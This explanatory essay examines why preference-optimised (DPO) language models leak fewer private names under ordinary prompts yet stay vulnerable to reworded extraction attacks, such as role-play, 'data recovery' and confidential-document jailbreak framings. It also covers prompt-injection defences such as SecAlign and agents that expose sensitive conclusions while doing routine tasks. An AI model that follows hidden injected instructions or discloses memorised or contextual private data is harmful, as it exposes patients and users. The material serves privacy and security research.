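# Why preference-optimised language models can leak less under ordinary prompts yet remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts

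## What leakage means and how preference optimisation reduces it

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or a program has marked one answer in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* and used it to improve summaries and dialogue. They proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO can also teach a model to withhold information, such as a patient's name.

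In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They fine-tuned it on German hospital discharge summaries (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of text). Then they applied DPO, with masked text as the preferred answer and the unmasked original as the rejected one. When they gave the model part of a real record to continue, it produced fewer names from the dataset than before DPO, but when they put the same text inside a request framed as data recovery, it produced almost as many as before.

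Both prompts are extraction attempts, so this case compares a weak attack with a stronger one and does not test everyday use. The same puzzle remains, because the weights are identical in both tests, yet most of the protection disappears when the framing of the prompt changes.

### What can leak

Leakage means output that discloses something the model should withhold. This includes memorised training data, secrets in the model's context, and forbidden content. A result about one of these may not hold for the others.

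Memorised training data is training text that a model can reproduce from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents built on language models, describes extracting this data as a direct result of memorisation. It treats contextual leakage separately. In contextual leakage, the private material comes from the model's current input, which can include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), documents from outside sources, and notes from earlier conversations.

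Leakage also includes disclosing forbidden content, such as directions for making a poison. This counts as a leak because the developer has prohibited it, even though the directions are nobody's personal data and the model may be able to assemble them from many harmless texts. The safe answer is usually a refusal.

The possible remedies depend on the kind of information leaked. A developer can at least try to remove a memorised name from the weights. A password in the system prompt was never in the weights, and the model often needs the surrounding text to do its job, so only the model's behaviour protects the password. Forbidden content overlaps with knowledge the developer wants to keep, since much of the chemistry that makes a model useful also applies to poisons.

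Research has covered these kinds of leakage unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8% or so covered agents that leak context, models that infer personal attributes, and models that gather scattered facts about a person. Evidence on secrets in the context therefore comes from a much smaller literature.

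### Tendency and capability

People can receive leaked data without seeking it. Mireshghallah and Li note that both innocent and malicious users may see regurgitated training data. *PrivAct* (2026) similarly divides violations of contextual privacy into active attacks and passive, benign interactions.

An adversarial prompt is an input designed to make the model leak, and an ordinary prompt is any other input. Spontaneous leakage, the rate of leakage under ordinary prompts, measures what the model tends to disclose. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the protected content, and it measures what an attacker can make the model disclose.

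In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured leakage under ordinary and adversarial prompts on the same models. They chose three models whose complete training text is public, so that they could check every output against it. Their ordinary prompts included everyday sentences and sentences from unseen sources close to the training data. For each adversarial prompt, they used the first 50 tokens of a real training document (a token is a word or part of a word). They drew ten outputs per prompt and counted those with at least 50 consecutive tokens copied verbatim from the training text. They found such copying in 0.4 to 0.9% of outputs for everyday sentences, 1.4 to 2.8% for sentences close to the training data, and 9.0 to 13.6% for adversarial prompts.

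These base models have had no preference training, so a gap between ordinary and adversarial prompts exists before DPO. Finding a gap after DPO therefore does not show that DPO caused it. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their figures to models with further training, which could strengthen or weaken the tendency.

Ordinary prompts also vary widely. With no prompt beyond a start-of-document marker, the largest of the three models, OLMo 3 32B, copied a long run in 41.4% of outputs, about three times the highest attack figure. Much of the copied text was mundane, and 72 of the 100 matches inspected for that model were code or coding exercises. Still, spontaneous leakage depends on both the model and the set of prompts, so a low rate on one set does not guarantee a low rate on another. It also depends on the number of attempts. Over ten outputs per prompt, 3.3 to 7.2% of the everyday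 sentences led to a long copied run at least once.

Barmina and colleagues compare a model's tendency to leak with its capability to leak by dividing the ordinary-prompt figure by the sum of the ordinary-prompt and attack figures. A score of 0.5 means the two figures are equal. They insist on reporting the raw figures beside this score, which is sensible because a training method that halved both kinds of leakage would leave the score unchanged.

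### From a reward to the DPO loss

Preference pairs for privacy are easy to write. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) created artificial identifiers and built pairs in which the preferred answer does not disclose the identifier and the rejected answer does. The way DPO uses such pairs follows from an older optimisation problem, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point.

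Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number for how good the answer is. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, the frozen copy of the model from which DPO starts. The problem is to find the model that earns the most reward without straying too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

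The average runs over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal D$. The second term is the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and it is zero when the two models agree on the prompt. It grows as the new model moves probability onto answers that the reference model rarely gave. To take a case with only two possible answers, a model that leaks 20% of the time and then 0.2% of the time has moved by a KL divergence of about 0.21. The setting $\beta$ (beta) fixes the price of each unit of movement, and a smaller beta makes movement cheaper. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty: it keeps the model near the answers on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward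 answer.

The problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns the part inside the outer average into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first piece does not depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the distributions match, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. In words, the ideal model is the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward over beta.

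Nobody can use that formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards and express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now bring in the preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, sets the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of rewards matters. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains contains no reward and no impossible sum, and a developer can simply choose the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded preferences most probable. That is the DPO loss:

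$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],$$

$$m=\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big],\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In a privacy pair, $y_w$ is the answer that withholds a name and $y_l$ is the answer that gives it. $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$ are the changes in each answer's log-probability since training began, and the margin is $m = \beta(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))$. At the start neither log-probability has changed, so the margin is 0, $\sigma(m)$ is one half, and the loss on the pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the margin. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so it is largest for pairs that the model still orders wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows.

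This loss has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, present only through the reference model.

### The odds of leaking

Dividing the margin by beta, taking exponentials and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\times\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m}{\beta}\Big),$$

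or in words: the odds of leaking after DPO equal the odds of leaking under the reference model, times $\exp(-\text{margin}/\beta)$. Odds of 1:4 mean one leaking answer for every four safe ones, which is a leakage rate of 20%.

A real model can leak or withhold a name in many ways. The equation holds for any one leaking answer against any one safe answer. It also holds for all leaking answers against all safe ones, provided that the margin uses the total probability of each group. However, the loss is computed only on the particular answers in the preference pairs.

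The equation is an identity that holds for every prompt, including attacks, regardless of training, so it can't be used to predict anything unless the margin is known. DPO optimises the margin only on the training pairs, because its loss is an average over a fixed dataset. On any other prompt, the margin is whatever the adjusted weights happen to produce. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalises beyond its training distribution. Their initial check applied a summarisation model trained on Reddit posts to news articles, which were not written to attack the model.

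Yang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell which pairs had been used in training. They scored each pair by essentially the margin divided by beta, with log-probabilities averaged per token. In one test, they took a 2-billion-parameter model trained only on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and compared the pairs used in training with unused pairs from the same pool. A randomly chosen used pair outscored a randomly chosen unused pair about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The margin therefore tended to be larger on the training pairs than even on other pairs of the same general kind.

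For the privacy pairs, the same figure stayed near chance, between 47 and 54%. These pairs all use artificial identifiers and presumably look much alike, so perhaps the margin spread from the used pairs to their near-copies. An attack prompt is much further from the training pairs than a near-copy is. The groups were small, with 17 to 55 pairs a side over three training runs, and the paper presents the breakdown as descriptive.

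The main result from Yang and colleagues needs similar care. Adding privacy pairs lowered the average log-probability per token that the 2-billion-parameter model gave to the identifiers, from −7.3 with no privacy pairs to −31.9 with the largest dose. But the test used the same pool of identifiers as the training pairs, and without privacy pairs, the DPO data contained none of these identifiers. The drop therefore shows that training suppressed strings the privacy pairs had introduced, and the test measured roughly what the training targeted. They ran no extraction attack and do not claim that the model resists one.

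This example applies the identity to hypothetical odds. Beta is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments and the value Yang and colleagues used. Suppose the reference model leaks at odds of 1:4 on an ordinary prompt, and an attack raises those odds to 99:1.

| Prompt | Reference odds of leaking | Margin | exp(−margin/0.1) | Leakage after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1:4 (20%) | 0.5 | 0.0067 | about 0.2% |
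| Ordinary | 1:4 (20%) | 0.1 | 0.37 | about 8% |
| Attack | 99:1 (99%) | 0.5 | 0.0067 | about 40% |
| Attack | 99:1 (99%) | 0.1 | 0.37 | about 97% |

With a margin of 0.5, DPO divides the odds of leaking by about 150 on both prompts. This makes leakage rare on the ordinary prompt, but two in five attacks still succeed, even though the training has carried over to the attack perfectly. A large gap between spontaneous leakage and attack success can therefore occur even if the margin does not shrink at all under attack. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to run the same attack on the model before and after DPO.

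The loss on a pair also depends only on the margin. If the attack prompt were in the training set, a margin of 0.5 would give the same loss as on the ordinary prompt, about 0.47, even though leakage would be 40% on the attack prompt and 0.2% on the ordinary one. Reducing leakage on the attack prompt to 0.2% would require a margin of about 1.1.

The effect also depends on beta. Szep and colleagues set it to 0.01 because they found that the more common 0.1 did not mask personal details well enough. At 0.01, even a margin of 0.05 divides the odds by about 150.

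Three possible explanations of the gap involve different parts of the formula, and because the factors multiply, more than one can be right. The first is that the training prompts do not cover attacks, so the margin shrinks on prompts unlike those in the pairs, as in the bottom row of the table. The second attributes the gap to the KL penalty, which penalises distance from the reference model but does not limit the odds of leaking under attack. The third is that DPO changes behaviour but leaves the stored information in place. The reference odds then remain high for any prompt that reaches the information, and the margin has to be large enough to offset them on every such prompt.

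## The measured gap in a study of hospital records

All three explanations assume that the gap exists. The hospital study by Szep and colleagues is a good check on this assumption because they ran the same attacks on one model before and after DPO. The apparent loss of protection when someone rewords the prompt depends heavily on what counts as a leaked name, and a model with no training on the hospital's records produces almost the same figures.

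### The letters and the training

The records are 26,306 German discharge letters from 1996 to 2014, from the orthopaedics department of the Technical University of Munich's university hospital. Such a letter covers the patient's history, diagnosis and treatment, and usually has a plan for follow-up care near the end. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write that plan.

The researchers searched the letters for names, dates, addresses and other personal details using pattern-matching rules, a larger language model and manual checks, and masked every detail they found in the plans. Names of patients and doctors therefore appear only in the model's input, and the task never requires the model to write one. If the fine-tuned model can still produce a patient's name, it has memorised a detail it didn't need for the task. This section calls the fine-tuned model the supervised model,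 and Llama before any of this training the base model.

Szep and colleagues then prepared data for DPO by sliding a 150-token window along the records and keeping the places where at least two personal details followed within the next 20 tokens. The masked and original versions of those 20 tokens formed each preference pair. This gave 5,636 training examples, all with the same system prompt telling the model to withhold personal details.

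With beta at 0.01, they used a very small learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above made the model mask far too much text and lose its other abilities.

Every training prompt was thus a stretch of ordinary record text under a privacy instruction. None of them pressed the model for names.

### Two ways to count a leaked name

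Szep and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts and read the answers, but who already has part of the training text. For instance, someone with an anonymised copy of a letter might try to recover the removed details. The true-prefix attack imitates this by giving the model the 50 tokens before a name in the real letter and checking the next 25 tokens of output. In the enhanced form, the prompt also includes the name's initial.

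Formally, a name $s$ of $N$ tokens is extractable from the preceding text $c$ if it is the most probable continuation of that length:

$$s=\arg\max_{|s'|=N} f_\theta(s'\mid c),$$

where $f_\theta(s'\mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives to continuation $s'$. Searching every possible continuation would take far too long, so the main tests use greedy decoding, which picks the single most probable token at each step.

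The exact-match count is the number of times the output contains the right name for that place in that letter. For the hospital data, Szep and colleagues treat a name as an exact match if it is at least 90% similar to the real one, so a small misspelling still counts.

The cross-match count is much looser and includes any generated name that matches a name anywhere in the dataset. If the next word in the real letter is "Keller" and the model writes "Schmidt", that is a miss on the first count but a hit on the second if a Schmidt appears in any other letter. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a definition of the same form, under which a model has memorised training data when its output contains information from any training continuation, whichever prefix it received.

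The generous count has some merit because it includes real patients' names even when they appear in the wrong letter. Its weakness is that an attacker can get a list of common German surnames from a telephone directory.

### What happens when the prompt changes

Szep and colleagues also tried three rewordings of the attack on the 1B model, each of which keeps the true prefix and adds a frame around it. The role-play framing presents the prefix as part of a confidential training text and asks for an exact continuation. The recovery framing presents the task as restoring lost data. The document framing, which they label a jailbreak, surrounds the prefix with the markings of a confidential document.

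These are the cross-match counts for names:

| Prompt | First letter given? | Base | Supervised | DPO | Change from supervised to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prefix | No | 1,940 | 1,604 | 1,163 | −27% |
| Plain prefix | Yes | 9,638 | 11,754 | 6,298 | −46% |
| Role-play | No | 44,304 | 44,138 | 43,461 | −1.5% |
| Role-play | Yes | 46,723 | 46,376 | 45,921 | −1.0% |
| Recovery | No | 45,637 | 46,186 | 45,124 | −2.3% |
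| Recovery | Yes | 49,153 | 49,315 | 48,392 | −1.9% |
| Document | No | 5,921 | 6,527 | 6,782 | +3.9% |
| Document | Yes | 6,846 | 6,573 | 6,588 | +0.2% |

With the plain prefix, DPO cuts the leak count by more than a quarter compared with the supervised model, and by nearly half when the prompt includes the first letter. Under the recovery framing, the reduction is only about 2%. Under the document framing, the DPO model leaks slightly more than the supervised one.

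How much protection is lost depends partly on whether the reduction is measured in matches or as a percentage. Without the first letter, DPO removes 441 matches under the plain prefix and 1,062 under the recovery framing, which is the stronger attack. With the first letter, it removes 5,456 under the plain prefix and 923 under the recovery framing. In both cases, the percentage removed is lower under the recovery framing, mostly because the total number of matches is so large.

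Those totals are already large before DPO. Switching from the plain prefix to the recovery framing multiplies the count by about 24 for the base model, 29 for the supervised model and 39 for the DPO model. DPO increases this ratio, but most of it was present before that training.

The exact-match counts look quite different:

| Prompt | Base | Supervised | DPO | Base, first letter given | Supervised, first letter given | DPO, first letter given |
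|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prefix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 | 31 |
| Role-play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 23 | 19 |
| Recovery | 2 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 29 | 23 |
| Document | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 | 20 | 8 |

Without the first letter, no combination of model and prompt yields more than two correct names. If rewording the prompt helped extract the records, it should increase the number of correct names. But with the first letter given, the DPO model's count of correct names falls from 31 under the plain prefix to 19, 23 and 8 under the rewordings. On this measure, the plain prefix is the strongest of the four attacks on the DPO model.

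The supervised model's 91 correct answers involve only 15 distinct names, and the base model's 25 correct answers also involve 15. DPO reduced the number of distinct names to 13, so most of its effect here was on how often a few names came up.

The exact matches give no sign that private records leak under attack, but there are too few of them to show that the records are safe. With counts this small, an attack that doubled true recall from one name to two could not be detected from this table.

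### The base model's score

The main problem with the cross-match result is that the base model scored about as high as the supervised model. The hospital kept its letters on internal systems, so Llama 3.2 1B had presumably not been trained on any of them before fine-tuning. Yet under the recovery framing, the base model's output matched names in the dataset 45,637 times. The supervised model produced only 549 more matches, about 1% of its total. Under the role-play framing, it produced slightly fewer than the base model.

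Recall is an even less plausible explanation for the number of distinct names. For a separate test of unlearning, Szep and colleagues used 6,000 names, which they describe as 20% of the names in the discharge letters, so the full set would be about 30,000. Under the recovery framing, the base model matched 17,282 distinct names, more than half of that set, although it had never processed the letters and so can't have remembered the names from them.

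A model could also get such a score in at least two other ways, by guessing names or by copying them from the prompt. If a prompt makes the model write more names, many will be common ones, and a hospital with tens of thousands of letters will have treated or employed someone with almost any common name. Copying can work because doctors' letters repeat names, so the 50 tokens before a name may contain another name or the same one. A model that answers a request for exact text by reprinting part of the prompt would produce matches without remembering the letter. The published counts do not distinguish between guessing, copying and recall.

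The postcode results show that guessing can inflate even the exact-match count. With the plain prefix, the base model gave the correct postcode 775 times, using only 19 distinct codes. A hospital's patients and correspondents tend to live nearby, so a few local codes will often be right. The number of correct postcodes fell to 30 after supervised training on the letters, and to 12 after DPO. The drop after training on the private data makes little sense if the extraction count measures memory of that data. Szep and colleagues describe the base model's correct postcodes as generic structured guesses that fine-tuning filters out.

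The study treats the plain prefix as a lower bound on what the model has memorised, because rewording the attack with the recovery framing increases the number of distinct matched names more than tenfold. The base model's results count against that reading, since its distinct matches rose from 719 to 17,282 under the same rewording, a bigger proportional rise than the supervised model's.

Subtracting the base model's score from the supervised model's does not isolate memorisation, because supervised training also changes how often the model writes names. The plans in the training data have masks where names would be, so the supervised model learned to write masks too. Szep and colleagues counted 4,507 masking placeholders in its output, compared with 1,788 before supervised training. The supervised model could therefore guess fewer names than the base model, recall a few more, and end up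 with a similar total.

Supervised training also appears to have left some trace of the names. Szep and colleagues found that the supervised model gave the real names in the letters clearly higher probabilities than the base model did. The supervised model may have memorised the names, or it may have learned what a German discharge letter looks like, including where a surname comes and what sort of surname to expect. Testing names from letters outside the training set would help to tell these explanations apart, since only the second effect should raise the probability of those names.

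That comparison is the central demand of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. To claim that a model has memorised a piece of text, they argue, a tester must also run the attack on similar text from outside the training data. The model can't have memorised the outside text, so its score there measures how far predictability alone will go. Their test compares the score of a candidate $s$ with the scores of $N$ outside items $W_1,\dots,W_N$:

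$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\text{score}(W_i)\ge\text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

A small $\hat p(s)$ means that hardly any outside items were as easy to generate as the candidate. If the tester accepts only candidates with $\hat p(s)\le 0.01$, an outside item will pass at most 1% of the time, provided the tester picked the outside items the same way as the candidates.

The correction matters a lot for short text. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to continue Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens in 7.54% of cases for passages from its training data. For the outside passages, they could certify a false-positive rate of 1.84%, about 24% as high. A surname is usually much shorter than ten tokens. They also examined prompts that contain the target text and tell the model to repeat it. An instruction-trained version of the model repeated training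 and outside passages equally often, as expected from copying, so their test found no evidence of memorisation.

A model does not always get a high score on text it was not trained on. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports a control in which the researchers ran their extraction procedure on copyrighted books with Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, and found no false positives. But that work looked for runs of 50 tokens, which a model very rarely matches by chance.

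The hospital study already contains most of what a matched test would need. Szep and colleagues held back 10% of the letters for validation and another 10% for testing. Names that occur only in those letters could serve as the items from outside the training data, tested with the same four prompts on all three models. A better comparison would follow the counterfactual definition in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which compares models trained with an item against models trained without it. This would require fine-tuning a second model on other letters from the same hospital, so that it learns the format of the letters but not the names being tested.

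### Repeated runs and larger models

Even the plain-prefix advantage varies a lot between training runs. Szep and colleagues repeated the supervised and DPO training of the 1B model with five random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices made during training). The mean cross-match count was 1,562 for the supervised models (standard deviation 1,073) and 1,343 for the DPO models (standard deviation 1,118). The standard deviation within each group is about five times the difference between the means.

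The comparison looks better for DPO run by run:

| Seed | Supervised | DPO | Change | Supervised, first letter given | DPO, first letter given | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1,604 | 1,163 | −27% | 11,754 | 6,298 | −46% |
| 24 | 376 | 346 | −8% | 10,078 | 8,817 | −13% |
| 2431 | 643 | 282 | −56% | 6,995 | 4,070 | −42% |
| 4444 | 2,925 | 2,877 | −2% | 7,043 | 4,981 | −29% |
| 555 | 2,262 | 2,045 | −10% | 13,307 | 10,485 | −21% |

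DPO lowers the count in all five pairs, with and without the first letter. If DPO had no effect and the count in each pair were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall about once in 32 tries. So the effect is probably real, but it is small and uneven. The mean count falls by 14% without the first letter and by 30% with it.

The reworded attacks match the run with seed 42. Of the five seeds, seed 42 has the largest percentage reduction when the first letter is given and the second largest when the letter is not given. The often-quoted drop from 1,604 to 1,163 is therefore a favourable case for DPO, and comparing it with the 2% advantage under the recovery framing exaggerates the loss of protection. The loss is smaller when the 2% is compared with the 14% average. Nobody knows how much the 2% would vary between seeds, because the rewordings were compared in only one run.

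Model size makes a much bigger difference than the seed. These are the cross-match counts with the plain prefix, with the number of distinct names in brackets:

| Model | Base | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,940 (719) | 1,604 (1,334) | 1,163 (1,009) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 945 (558) | 4,803 (1,236) | 532 (457) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,781 (1,002) | 5,469 (310) | 18 (18) |

At 8B, DPO reduces matches from 5,469 to 18. The supervised model's matches include only 310 distinct names, each produced about 18 times on average. Distinct names fall by 94%, to 18. With the first letter given, total matches fall from 7,564 to 43. When Szep and colleagues drew 32 random outputs per prefix instead of one greedy output, correct names fell from 226 to 14. They suggest that larger models make better use of the preference signal.

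DPO reduced the 8B model's count to 18, far below the base model's 1,781. If DPO had merely erased what the model learned from the letters, the count should have returned to somewhere near the base model's. The DPO model has apparently almost stopped writing names in this setting, including the ordinary guesses that the base model makes. It learned this from training pairs whose preferred answers have masks in place of names. Its follow-up plans became modestly worse, with their similarity score against the real plans falling from 0.739 to 0.701.

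The 8B model would be the most informative one to attack with reworded prompts, because its protection depends on avoiding names altogether. Szep and colleagues report no such run, and all the figures in their comparison of attacks match the 1B model. The recovery framing might raise the 8B model's count from 18 to tens of thousands, or the model might keep avoiding names. The 1B results are a poor guide to which would happen, because DPO had changed that model much less.

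### Ordinary prompts and prompts without hints

The hospital study has no measure of spontaneous leakage, because all four prompts contain 50 tokens of a real private letter. PROPME, a method from Barmina and colleagues, does measure it, by comparing copying under ordinary prompts with copying under true prefixes. The researchers searched the training text for each candidate sentence and discarded any that occurred there, because it would act as a true prefix. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. They then scored each output by the share of its words that fall in long stretches also found in a training document. The propensity score is copying under ordinary prompts as a share of copying under both kinds of prompt combined, so 0.5 means equal copying. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.201 for sentence prompts, but was 0.744 for OLMo 3 with no prompt at all.

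PROPME shows a similar difference between exact matches and cross-matches. Under the prefix attack, only 1.0 to 2.2% of outputs continued the document that the prefix came from, and most of the long copied runs came from other documents. A test that checks only for the correct continuation would miss that copying, so it is reasonable to count matches anywhere in the data. This works in PROPME because a match must be 50 tokens long, whereas the hospital study applies the same idea to single names.

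One of the PROPME comparisons could be adapted to test DPO. It compares Comma with DFM Decoder, which its developers made by training Comma further on mostly Danish text. Barmina and colleagues gave both models the same prefixes from Comma's original training data, and 13.6% of Comma's outputs contained a long copied run, compared with 11.4% of DFM Decoder's. Repeating the comparison with DPO in place of the Danish training would measure leakage before and after DPO, under both ordinary prompts and attacks. But PROPME has so far covered only base models, so its results don't show how DPO affects the score.

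An ordinary prompt can still give the answer away. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information*, propose a test for this that they call cue-resistant memorisation. They take the longest run of characters that the prompt $p$ shares with the private detail $s$, and divide its length by the length of the detail:

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

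If the prompt already contains "Keller" and the target is "Keller", the cue is 1. The first-letter hint in the enhanced attack gives a cue of at least one sixth for the same name. Luo and colleagues then calculate the success rate using only the prompts whose cue is below some threshold. (They adjust the formula for email addresses and phone numbers, to deal with things like punctuation.)

They applied this to three multilingual models with public training data, in 32 languages, using the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number as the prompt. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, produced the correct email address 527 times (1.1% of cases) and the correct phone number 118 times. Almost all the successes came from prompts with strong cues. For email addresses, the average cue was 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed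 a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by only a digit or two. With the threshold at 0.5, the success rate for email addresses dropped to nearly zero.

Luo and colleagues also tested details from outside the training data, and the models could reconstruct those too when the hints were strong. A correct answer to a strongly hinted prompt is therefore poor evidence of memory. But the model may have memorised the detail as well as being given the hint, so discarding hinted prompts will discard some true recall. Luo and colleagues concluded that hints explain reported leaks better than memory does, but this may not hold for the hospital letters. They tested pretrained models without fine-tuning, and an email address often follows from its owner's name in a way that a patient's name does not follow from a diagnosis.

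The filter would be easy to apply to the hospital data, though. A tester would drop every prompt whose 50-token prefix contains a name the model then produces, and recount the cross-matches under the recovery framing. If copying explains the base model's 45,637 matches, most of them should disappear. Matches on common names that the model guessed would remain, and removing those would require a comparison with letters outside the training set.

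## Whether the same gap appears with secrets, tools and injected instructions

The hospital study counted names that a model might have guessed or copied. Experiments with planted secrets mostly avoid that problem, because a model is very unlikely to guess an invented password. But most of these experiments test finished models trained with several methods, so a gap in leakage between direct requests and attacks can't be traced to DPO.

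### Models compared before and after DPO

An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a calendar or a search engine. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that leak while carrying out harmless requests. In one example, a user asks for help with an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a recruiter's contact card, and a search about non-compete clauses. If it combines these, the report may reveal to the user's manager that the user is looking for another job.

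One study tested six models on 1,000 synthetic cases in which no single tool result reveals the sensitive conclusion and the task can be completed without needing the conclusion. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases.

Their remedy, TOP-Align, fine-tunes a model on safe answers, then uses DPO to train it to prefer safe answers to flawed ones. In a test on 500 new cases, Qwen3-32B leaked in 78.4% before training, 71.2% after fine-tuning and 64.8% after DPO. DPO therefore accounts for 32 fewer leaks, just under half of the total reduction. Task completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%, so the model had not simply started refusing.

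The effect is modest: if the whole test set is treated as one prompt, DPO reduced the odds of leaking by a factor of about 1.3. The test conditions were also favourable, because the new cases were built by the same process as the training cases. An automated judge decided what counted as a leak. It agreed with human reviewers on about 90% of a sample from the main benchmark, so a 6-point difference in one model needs to be replicated. Qiao and colleagues excluded attackers, so their study leaves open whether the improvement would survive an adversarial prompt.

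SecAlign is a DPO defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside text that the model has to process, such as an email or a web page. It trains the model to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow the hidden one. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to ask for private data, although obeying such an instruction is not itself leakage.

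*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested SecAlign on 1,168 examples designed to separate three behaviours. Suppose the task is to list the universities in a document, and hidden text in it asks which state another university is in. A model that obeys the hidden text names the state. A model that treats the text as part of the document adds that university to the list, and a model that ignores the text leaves the university out.

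| Model | Obeyed the hidden text | Ignored it | Processed it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

(A row can add up to more than 100%, because a model can translate a hidden question and also answer it.)

DPO removed almost all of the failures on these attacks, which counts against any general claim that preference training can't lower attack success. The contrast with the hospital study may be less sharp than it looks, because SecAlign's training pairs contain injected instructions, while the hospital pairs contained no attacks. Hermon and colleagues also fixed every attack in advance and left adaptive attacks to future work, so the 0.7% doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by revising the text after each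 failure. The rate varies even among fixed attacks. In 252 scenarios with tools, the 8B model obeyed the hidden instruction 6.0% of the time with SecAlign and 26.6% without it.

Part of SecAlign's security comes from dropping text. Among the examples where the original 8B model obeyed the hidden instruction, the SecAlign version processed the text correctly in 54.0% and ignored it in 36.6%. Ignoring a suspicious sentence may be fine in a summary, but it is a mistake in a translation. On document editing, where the model should keep everything it was not asked to change, the SecAlign version ignored the hidden text in 53.5% of cases. An attack success rate doesn't show how often this happens, because it counts both ignoring the text and processing it correctly as successful defence.

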